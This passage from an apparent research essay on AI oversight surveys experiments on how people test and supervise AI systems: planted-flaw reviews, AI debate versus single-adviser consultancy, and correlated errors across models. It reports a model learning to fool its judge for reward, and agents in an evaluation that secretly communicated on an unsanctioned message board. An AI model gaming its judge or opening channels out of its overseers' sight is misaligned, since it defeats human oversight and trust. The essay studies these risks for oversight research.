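A learner could instead predict events that anyone can observe, such as whether a power line will overload on Friday. Anyone can then check the predictions against what happened, so a good score shows that the learner's beliefs fit the facts, whether or not the AI agrees with them.

But the learner can get a good score by copying. If the AI is right in 190 of 200 yes-or-no forecasts, so is a learner who repeats them all. Only the AI's 10 mistakes give the learner a chance to show independent judgement. Suppose another learner disagrees with the AI 20 times and is right 8 times. This learner has caught most of the AI's mistakes but raised 12 false alarms. Their score is 186, lower than the copier's, but they would be far more useful as an overseer wherever a missed mistake does much more harm than a false alarm.

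The learner should also commit to a forecast before seeing the AI's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions where a model had low confidence and human judgement was most needed. Seeing the model's suggested answers made people more accurate where the model was right, but gave no meaningful gain where it was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a better arrangement for checking facts. When people saw only the evidence an AI had collected, without its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent on items where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, the evidence did not lower their accuracy, which was 64.0 per cent with it and 61.5 per cent without help.

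### Finding planted flaws

The most direct way to test an overseer is to put flaws in some of the AI's plans and see whether the overseer rejects them. Several recent experiments did something similar with people who already knew the field, and many of those people missed the flaws.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, although the researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79 per cent of the failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

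Skill in Python helped. Beginners fixed 16.7 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced ones 57.1 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that long experience with an AI system may not make up for an overseer's lack of knowledge of the practice.

Doctors did better, but bad advice still lowered their scores. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning,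 compared with 84.9 per cent for those with unaltered advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants consulted the advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, which can't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

People can miss flaws even when the subject is ordinary. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people work with an AI agent on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Taking part in the planning didn't teach people when to trust the result, and the researchers suspect that plausible but wrong plans misled them. Almost anyone can discuss booking a flight, so fluency in a subject evidently doesn't guarantee a careful review.

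Other studies are more encouraging. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help gave up a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7 per cent of the time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people checking court cases caught most of an AI assistant's mistakes, although people working alone did worse than the assistant on every legal requirement. An overseer therefore doesn't have to be better than an AI to catch its errors. But the reviewers applied legal requirements that people had written, and they hadn't learned the law from the assistant.

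Planted flaws also need careful design. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 AI models reviewed code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, they missed 9 of 504 planted bugs but 28 of 504 real ones. The real bugs were mistakes that other language models had made while trying to write correct code. A planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, whereas a real one sits in code that a model generated to look right. If human reviewers are similar, an overseer who catches every planted flaw may still miss flaws the AI introduced itself.

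The tester must also count false alarms. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8 per cent of the bugs in Mahmud's main test, but rejected 58.8 per cent of the correct designs. Some of its correct rejections cited defects that didn't exist, so a learner should have to identify the flaw as well as reject the plan.

Even then, the score can penalize a very good reviewer for finding real errors that weren't planted. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and counted every other finding as a false alarm, even if it was a real defect in the original document. In an ordinary field, an expert could check such a finding and correct the score, but in a field that only the AI understood, a tester could mistake the reviewer's best finding for an error.

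### An invented example

The following example is invented. An overseer has learned from an AI system which power-grid schedules it calls brittle. A tester shows the overseer 40 new schedules, of which the AI labels 20 brittle and 20 sound, and the overseer matches the AI on 30. The probability of doing at least this well by tossing a coin is

[C(40, 30) + C(40, 31) + … + C(40, 40)] ÷ 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0011

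Here C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to get exactly *k* of the 40 right. Chance would produce such a score about once in a thousand tries, so the overseer has almost certainly learned something about how the AI uses "brittle". But the calculation doesn't depend on whether the AI uses the word sensibly. If the AI called a schedule brittle whenever its file name had an even number of letters, an overseer who had partly noticed this pattern could also match the AI's answers 30 times.

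The same overseer then reviews 20 of the AI's plans, including five in which the tester has planted flaws, such as counting one reserve generator twice. The overseer approves all 20, so 15 of the decisions are correct. That is 75 per cent, the same as the 30 out of 40 on the first test. But someone who knew nothing would expect to score 50 per cent on the first test, and could score 75 per cent on the second by approving every plan without reading it.

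Signal detection theory separates two things that a single percentage mixes up. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models acting as overseers, calls them sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity is how well an overseer can tell flawed work from sound work. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer needs before rejecting anything. Sensitivity increases with the gap between two rates:

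- share of flawed plans rejected = 0 ÷ 5 = 0
- share of sound plans rejected = 0 ÷ 15 = 0

There is no gap, so the review provides no evidence that the overseer can tell flawed plans from sound ones. But five flaws are too few to prove that they can't. Someone who catches 45 per cent of such flaws would still miss all five about one time in 20. The overseer may also have doubted the flawed plans but trusted the AI too much to act on those doubts.

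The tester could check whether the overseer can tell flawed plans from sound ones by asking them to pick the five plans they would least like to approve. Someone guessing at random would pick four or more of the flawed plans only about once in 200 tries. An overseer who did that well would have some sensitivity to flaws and would mainly need encouragement to reject plans. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that overseers need access to the relevant information. If the plans never listed the generators, nobody could have noticed that one appeared twice, and the tester should rewrite the test.

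The two results are compatible, because the overseer learned "brittle" from examples in which the AI's label always counted as right, and learning it that way required no practice at finding mistakes in the AI's work.

### Raising an objection

Collins showed that he understood LIGO's noise by asking Barish questions that exposed a gap in Barish's argument. An overseer could challenge an AI system in the same way, and finding a weak point would be good evidence of the overseer's interactional expertise. But the tester can't just count how often the AI concedes, because language models often concede to bad objections.

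In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and showed one model the other's answer, either as a user's objection or beside its own answer for comparison. Models accepted the rival answer more often when it came as an objection. Detailed reasoning made them more likely to accept it even when the conclusion was wrong, and casual remarks swayed them more than formal criticism. An overseer who wrote a long, confident and mistaken objection could therefore get a model to accept a wrong answer. These models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may concede less.

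*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates regressive concessions, in which a model abandons a correct answer, from progressive ones, in which it abandons a wrong answer. The same distinction gives a measure of how much an AI's concessions are worth:

value of a concession = share of objections it accepts when it is wrong − share it accepts when it is right

If an AI accepts 70 per cent of valid objections and the same share of invalid ones, the overseer can't use its concessions to judge whether an objection is valid. The tester can calculate these rates only for questions with known answers.

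When no answers are known, the tester could mix the overseer's objections with invented ones of similar length and tone. If the AI revised its plans just as readily for the invented ones, the overseer would get no credit for the revisions. The tester could also give credit only when an objection revealed a fact that someone else could confirm. Barish's admission that noise could depend on a detector's configuration was worth more than a polite "you may be right", because people could later look for such noise in the finished machines.

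### Teaching someone else

The learner could also teach a second person who has never used the AI, and that person could then take the same tests. If the second person does well, the learner must have put something useful into words that people can understand without the AI's help. This would rule out the possibility that the learner and the AI had only developed a private shorthand, as the isolated pairs did in the drawing experiments.

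By Michie's strictest standard, the second person must also do better than a third who studied only the AI's examples. The two would need similar backgrounds, because an advanced programmer who found hidden defects after a lesson might have found them without it.

This test is more useful if the second person has to find planted flaws than if they have to predict the AI's labels. A good score at finding flaws shows that people can pass on a skill an overseer needs, while a good score at predicting labels shows that they can pass on the AI's usage, including its mistakes.

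### When nobody knows the answer

These tests don't all survive equally well as a field moves beyond human knowledge.

| Test | What supplies the right answer | When no human knows the field |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's labels | The AI's own behaviour | Still works |
| Predicting outcomes | Observation | Works for effects that people can observe in time |
| Finding planted flaws | An expert, experiment or simulation that confirms the flaw | Works only where an experiment or simulation can do this |
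| Raising objections | Facts that the objection brings out | Works only where someone can confirm those facts |
| Teaching someone else | Whichever test that person takes | No better than that test |

Testing whether the learner can predict the AI's labels remains usable longest as human practitioners lose the ability to judge, but it gives the weakest evidence that the learner can oversee the AI. The planted-flaw test is the most informative, but it is among the first to become hard to run, because whoever plants a flaw has to know that it is one.

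A simulation can sometimes replace the expert. Mahmud accepted a pair of chip designs only if the correct one passed a simulated test and the faulty one failed. Even so, 6 of the first 120 "faulty" designs had nothing wrong with them and had failed because of quirks in the simulation. These 6 accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers had apparently missed. Mahmud discovered this by inspecting the designs, which requires understanding chips. In a field that no human understood, nobody could have caught the mistake, and the reviewers' correct answers would still be marked wrong.

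The AI could plant the flaws itself, but the test would then depend on the honesty of the system the overseer is supposed to check. The AI might also choose the kinds of flaw it had taught the overseer to notice, and it could not plant a kind it didn't recognise.

Rare errors create a further problem. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when people can safely stop reviewing an AI's work. If a proportion *q* of plans are flawed, the chance that *n* randomly chosen plans are all sound is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

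*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *q*

To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one plan in 1,000 has a serious flaw, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 plans and find no serious flaws. Each check counts only if the reviewer would have recognised a flaw. People are also more likely to miss flaws when they are rare, so a test in which a quarter of the plans are flawed will probably overstate how well an overseer performs in daily work.

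*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that AI systems may produce theories that predict accurately but that scientists can't debate, extend or recognise as failing. Such a theory would keep passing outcome tests until it broke down, and nobody would have known where to expect the failure.

Until then, testers could plant flaws in the parts of a field that people still understand and assume that an overseer who catches them will do as well elsewhere. That is a big assumption, given that Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 75 per cent of the hidden defects in a billing task and 8 per cent in another task, although both were short exercises in the same programming language.

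## Can a second AI supply the missing disagreement?

An overseer who can't find the flaws in an AI system's plans could ask a second AI to look for them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a version of this in 2018 and called it debate. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less informed judge decides which one is right. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

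Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge has only one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in a consultancy. An overseer with only one source is in the same position.

### One adviser or two

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran both arrangements with people in every role, many of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the advisers could read and the judge could not. Each question had two possible answers, one of them right. A consultancy had four steps:

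1. The researchers gave the consultant one of the answers at random, so half the time the consultant had to defend the wrong one.
2. The judge stated how likely each answer seemed.
3. The consultant argued for the assigned answer in up to 1,500 characters. Up to 500 of these could be quotations, which the software marked as genuine.
4. The judge asked questions, revised the probabilities and chose whether to continue or stop.

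In a debate, each answer had its own adviser, with half as much space. The advisers wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns, so each could attack what the other had said. Judges earned a score in both arrangements:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

A judge who said 50 per cent at the start and stopped would score −1. The average was −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies, so by this measure the average judge would have done better not to consult the lone adviser. Judges still chose the right answer in 74 per cent of consultancies, compared with 84 per cent of debates, but they lost points for long conversations and for being confident when they were wrong.

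Consultants with the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. Nobody else in the conversation had read the story, so nobody else could mention the missing passage. Collins would have had the same trouble with Barish if he had never talked to Spero.

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 played the advisers. GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly that judges rejected them 87 per cent of the time, which made consultancy look safer than it would be with an adviser better at deceiving judges.

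### Later experiments with AI advisers

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories and a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Making debaters more persuasive made AI judges more accurate, but making consultants more persuasive made the judges less accurate. A persuasive debater with the wrong answer faces an equally persuasive opponent who has better evidence, while a consultant has no opponent.

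Two newer experiments used facts about the world instead of stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges were sceptical of mainstream views on the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had 507 participants and used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about ten little-known technologies.

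The table shows how often judges chose the right answer. Where it gives two starting figures, the first is for the people who then had a consultancy and the second for those who read or took part in a debate.

| Subject and advisers | Judges | Before or without advice | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human advisers | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, GPT-4 | People | not measured | 80% | 78% |
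| Stories, GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Stories, GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o | People | 61% and 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Little-known technologies, Claude Opus 4.5 | People | 51% and 41% | 49% | 58% |

In the two newer experiments, people who had talked to a single adviser were no more accurate than before. In Rahman and colleagues' study, half of the judges who began with the right answer changed their minds after meeting a consultant who defended the wrong one. Consultancy also raised confidence more than debate did among judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong throughout.

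Debate helped in both cases, but 58 per cent is a poor score when guessing would get 50. The story experiments gave judges quotations they could trust, which these people mostly lacked. Khan and colleagues warn that without such quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical devices such as jargon and padding moved verdicts about detective stories by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

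### An adviser that believes its own mistake

Most of these consultancies exaggerate the overseer's problem, because an overseer's AI would not normally defend an answer chosen by coin toss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised assigned-answer consultancy as a baseline for this reason. An AI that argues for what it believes will usually be right, but the judge still has to notice when it is wrong.

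Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, examined this case in a larger study of nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with AI judges that were mostly weaker than the advisers. Debate beat assigned-answer consultancy on every task. But when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. When there was an article to read, judges did best by simply reading it.

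The researchers then looked only at consultancies in which the adviser happened to be defending the answer it would have chosen itself. Its own choice was correct on 71 to 88 per cent of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices and somewhat more of the right ones.

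Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also let the critic choose its side. One model wrote a program or answered a logic puzzle, a critic decided whether to agree with the answer, and an AI judge then ruled on the answer. In three of the five model pairings, the critic improved the judge's decisions, mostly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

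The critic in those two pairings was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also tended to summarise the critic's remarks as testimony instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible, and it implies that the overseer must check the critic's claims. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the overseer has to run the program on that input. After that, they hardly need the rest of the argument, and Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit and later rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

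### Does the judge learn anything that lasts?

All these figures measure verdicts on single questions. Michael and colleagues prevented people from judging two questions about the same story, so that nothing would carry over from one to the next. That makes sense for testing debate, but interactional expertise consists largely of what does carry over between questions.

Carro and colleagues came closest to measuring it. Some of their participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, the debate might be about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The second question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Someone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should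 find the second question easy.

These participants were right 58 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. Carro and colleagues think the benefit did transfer, because people who answered the original question scored about the same. But the difference between the two groups could plausibly have been anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, too wide a range to settle whether the benefit transferred. The experiment also tested people straight after a single short debate. Collins heard physicists disagree for years, and none of these experiments can show whether a few hundred debates would have the same effect on an overseer.

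### Arguing with a copy

In the debates with AI advisers described so far, both sides were usually the same model with different instructions. This can still be useful, because a model defending a plan may leave out a weakness that it would mention if told to attack the plan.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to argue with itself about mathematics. In one role, called Alice, it solved a problem. In the other, called Bob, it criticised the solution. A weaker model voted several times on whether Alice was right, and the votes set the rewards:

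- Alice's reward = share of votes for Alice
- Bob's reward = 1 − Alice's reward

When the researchers left Bob out, Alice's rewards kept rising while her answers got worse, because she was learning to fool the judge. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 and stayed near its peak for much longer. Replacing the judge with a program that knew the right answers gave 77.3 per cent. Arguing with a copy therefore closed a little under half of the gap:

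(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

In early trials, however, Bob won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favored, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. An overseer might also prefer longer critiques.

A copy of a model can't correct a mistake that it shares with the original and has no way to discover. If the model misunderstands how power lines fail, two copies debating each other will both rely on that misunderstanding, and the overseer will hear them argue only about other things.

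Copies of a model can also persuade one another to give up correct answers. Carro and colleagues put AI judges into groups of seven to discuss debates, after instructing some of them to start from a false belief. When all seven were the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In groups drawn from several models, these figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. The mixed groups also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement.

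### How much does another developer's model add?

The obvious remedy is to get the second opinion from a different company's AI. Gemini helped Brooks in this way, but seemingly because it came to his story fresh, not because another company made it. How much another company's model adds in general depends on correlated errors, meaning how often different AI systems are wrong on the same questions and in the same way.

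In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means the errors were unrelated and 1 means they always coincided. Across all the leading models tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different developers as between Google's own models.

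An invented example shows what this does to a second opinion. Suppose two AI systems each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about power-grid schedules, and each is wrong on a proportion *p* = 0.1 of them. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then

chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| | Unrelated errors (*ρ* = 0) | Correlated errors (*ρ* = 0.56) | Identical errors (*ρ* = 1) |
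|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's 100 errors that the other AI contradicts | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Adviser's 100 errors that the other AI repeats | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Chance that an answer is wrong when both agree | 1.2% | 6.6% | 10% |

At the measured correlation between the two systems' errors, their agreement reduces the chance of a mistake only from 10 per cent to 6.6 per cent. Agreement would be strong evidence if their errors were unrelated. The second AI's contradictions on 40 questions where the adviser is wrong are still useful, but it will also contradict the adviser on 40 questions where the adviser is right. The overseer has to settle all 80 disputes some other way.

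Asking more systems doesn't help much. Statisticians estimate how many independent opinions a group of *n* correlated ones is worth by

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

The three models in this test were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. With the same correlation, a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than 1.8. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. The test counted an answer as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these errors may have been reasonable readings.

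Better models may not supply the missing disagreement. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance, and more accurate models shared more errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues summarise *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) as reaching the same conclusion about capable models. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

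Some measurements are more encouraging. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family but 0.34 between families, so changing developer did help. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, but it measured how far responses strayed, not whether they were wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared very few errors with small open models, but adding the small models to a vote made it slightly less accurate than a vote among the three leading models alone. An overseer can evidently get independent objections from a weaker AI, but many of them will be bad.

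Different models may also produce similar ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that they give strikingly similar responses even to open-ended requests, and that their metaphors about time fall into just two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined the metaphors and did not find two clusters. They also objected that the original study used responses to unrelated requests as its baseline, which makes any two answers to the same request look alike. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the effect is real. They did find that changing the instructions made responses more varied, so an overseer who keeps getting the same objection could try asking differently.

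All of this assumes that the systems are separate, which an overseer can't take for granted. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

These correlations matter most to an overseer who counts votes. A debater assigned to attack an answer may expose an error it would have made itself, if it knows enough to recognise it. But if only one AI has mastered a field, a model from another company would not know the field at all. It could learn the field from the first AI, but then it might learn its mistakes along with its vocabulary. If it worked the field out for itself, the two systems might mean different things by "brittle", or one of them might not have the word.

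### Checks that don't give advice

A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so Bob's long critiques would have had no effect on one. Mathematicians used proof checkers on several AI-written proofs in 2026. A proof checker can correct a learner without depending on any model's training, and in mathematics, where proving things is the practice, it also gives the learner some contact with practice. But it can't check whether a definition means what the overseer thinks. An AI could correctly prove that its schedules are never "brittle" under a definition that ignores half the power lines.

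Experiments can expose errors that every AI shares, because a power line can overload even when no AI expected it to. They restore contact with practice and can correct the overseer as well as the AI. But they are slow and sometimes dangerous, and they reveal only the effects that someone thought to measure. If the AI chooses the experiment, it may avoid the conditions in which its plan would fail.

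A second AI seems most useful as a critic that names the test the plan is most likely to fail, so that the overseer can run it. The result counts even if the critic isn't honest or independent, and the overseer doesn't have to decide which AI argued better. A critic that shares the adviser's blind spot may suggest a useless test, but nobody will mistake its agreement for evidence.

Inspecting an AI's internals reveals more about the AI than about the subject it teaches. Schut and colleagues found concepts in AlphaZero's activations without asking AlphaZero to describe them. Researchers could similarly find out whether an AI's "brittle" label depends on power lines, as the AI told the overseer, or on something irrelevant such as the schedule's file name. That would correct a false account of how the AI uses the word, but it wouldn't show whether the concept is a good guide to blackouts, since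 a model can describe its own reasoning accurately and still be wrong about the grid.

None of these checks can judge whether a learner is fluent, because none of them can hold a conversation. An AI from another developer could hold one, and if it had mastered the field separately, it would be a better examiner than the overseer's teacher. But its marks would still duplicate the teacher's to the extent that the two systems made the same mistakes.

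### What is worth debating?

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the question and either one answer to judge or two to choose between, whereas an overseer has to find the question. Debate can help with this when the overseer already has a claim to test. If an AI opponent had challenged Barish's claim that LIGO only had to copy the prototype at a larger scale, it would very likely have mentioned power recycling. Debate can therefore restore visible disagreement, including some that a confident expert would never have volunteered.

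But an opponent told to attack every plan will find an objection to every plan. Spero's worry about noise deserved attention partly because he still held it when it was unpopular. An objection that an AI produces on request has no such history. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told Bob to act as an "Honest Broker", who confirms correct solutions and criticises only flaws that matter. In mathematics, the flaws that matter are fairly clear because they change the answer. In a new field, the critic would need to be able to judge which flaws matter, which is the skill the overseer was hoping to acquire.

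The gravitational-wave physicists who ignored the fringe paper about detectors didn't debate it first, and many of their reasons had nothing to do with its equations. A capable AI could defend that paper well enough to occupy a newcomer for an afternoon, and there are thousands of papers like it.

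## Can the learners become the community?

If twenty people learned a field from the same AI, they could discuss it with each other, disagree, and notice when one of them had misunderstood a word. Physicists correct one another in this way, and every physicist began as a learner. But because the twenty had the same teacher, they might also just confirm one another's mistakes. Several groups of people have already taken up ideas from machines, and some did much more than repeat them.

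### A strategy that outlived its machines

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, paid 1,155 people to play a short game. Players made ten moves along the links of a network, and each link changed their score by somewhere between −50 and +400 points. They could see only the links that led out of their current position. Someone who avoided losses could collect 200 points per move. The links worth 400 points lay beyond at least three that cost 50 points each, so the highest possible scores were:

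- avoiding losses: 10 × 200 = 2,000
- accepting three early losses: 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half the populations contained only people. In the other half, the first generation had five people and three machine players, which had learned the game by reinforcement learning. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, chose one as a teacher, and watched and copied that player's moves. They knew a teacher might be a machine, but weren't told which players were machines.

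Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, only one discovered the strategy of accepting early losses for a better result later, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90 per cent of the second generation chose a machine as their teacher. After the machines had gone, the strategy survived in every later generation in 9 of the 15 mixed populations and died out in the other 6. Between 30 and 50 per cent of people in each later generation could state it in writing.

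The benefit may have shrunk over the generations. The mixed populations scored 405 points more than the human-only ones in the first generation of learners, but only 229 points more in the last. Both estimates are imprecise, and one human-only population had discovered the strategy in the meantime, so this is weak evidence that the benefit faded.

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to last. People must be unlikely to find it themselves, able to learn it and pass it on, and able to see that it works better. Pilot experiments illustrated the first two conditions, as players discovered simple strategies without any machine and couldn't learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. In a simulation that illustrated the third, a machine's strategy spread when learners copied the highest scorer they could see, but adding machines made no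 lasting difference when learners copied somebody at random.

The game met the third condition by showing learners the scores of their potential teachers. Plans for a power grid have no score that everyone can trust. If the AI graded its own pupils, newcomers would choose to learn from whoever agreed with it most, and the group would preserve the AI's mistakes as reliably as its discoveries.

The strategy was also simple enough to state in a sentence of ordinary English. Players never had a good reason to reject it, because the researchers had already removed the networks, about 9 per cent of them, in which avoiding losses scored better than seeking them out. Players also couldn't discuss the game, because they passed on only their moves. A group can evidently keep a machine's practice going for a while, but these players had no chance to criticize one another's play.

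### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have had ten years to argue about what they learned from machines. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver, who watched the second game as part of DeepMind's team, recalls its 37th move. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board, although players learn from a young age to play one only on the third or fourth. Players were so shocked that they thought the program's operator might have made a mistake. Silver says that people now consider the move reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge.

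AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned only by playing itself, rediscovered the joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, during 40 days of training. It then abandoned some of them for its own sequences, which Silver says are now the norm in top-level competition. Players already had names for most of what happens in a corner, and anyone who doubted a new sequence could try it against another person.

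Shin and colleagues (2023) compared professional Go players' moves from before and after AlphaGo, and found that the later moves were better and more novel. They judged quality with a Go program, which has the same weakness as scoring grandmasters against AlphaZero's moves. Brinkmann and colleagues also cite evidence that some changes in opening play look less alien compared with the history of the game. Neither finding shows how much players understand. A professional can learn from a program that a joseki is good and play it for years without being able to explain what was wrong with the old one.

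A whole community can also overlook a serious weakness in its teacher. Players had studied with KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, for years before researchers trained another program specifically to beat it. That program won by exploiting a kind of encircled group of stones that KataGo evaluated badly. A strong amateur then learned the technique and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

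KataGo's users probably missed the weakness because they played KataGo to learn from it, and the positions that expose the weakness rarely arise in sensible play. The researchers found it by trying to make KataGo lose. But once they published it, any good player could follow the trick on a board and see that it worked. A group of overseers could copy this arrangement by giving some members the job of making the AI fail.

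### A month with a new proof

Go programs produce moves without explanations, so people have to work out the reasons. The mathematicians who read OpenAI's proofs in autumn 2026 had an advantage over Go players, because a proof has to include the reasoning behind its conclusion.

One of these proofs concerned the multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method students learn takes about *n*³ multiplications to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, or *ω*, is the smallest power that methods can approach. By 2026, mathematicians had shown, after decades of work, that *ω* was at most about 2.371. In October, OpenAI released an AI-written proof that it was at most 9/4, or 2.25. People outside the company soon re-proved the result in several ways (Maier, 2026, *Matrix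 Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) gives a dated list of the releases and results. On 6 October, OpenAI released its proof for tables of complex numbers, together with a version for the proof checker Lean. The next day, three separate releases, one of them by Amanov and colleagues, extended the computer-checked result to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Within another week, other people had proved bounds for rectangular tables. By 27 October, Shpilka (2026) had explained the proof and given an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

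A simplified version appeared on 9 November. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, list seven other reworkings and developed theirs independently. Like OpenAI's proof, it relies on the multiplication of polynomials, such as 3 + 2*x* + *x*². Two polynomials with *a* coefficients each have a product with 2*a* − 1 coefficients, and finding the product takes only about 2*a* − 1 multiplications. Doğan and colleagues define a quantity *P*(*a*, *a*), which measures how much matrix multiplication one can get out of such a product. It can't be very large, because the product is so cheap. But one long product can also do the work of three shorter ones, and repeated use of this fact shows that *P*(*a*, *a*) can't be very small:

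*a*^(4/3) ≤ *P*(*a*, *a*) ≤ (2*a* − 1)^(3/*ω*)

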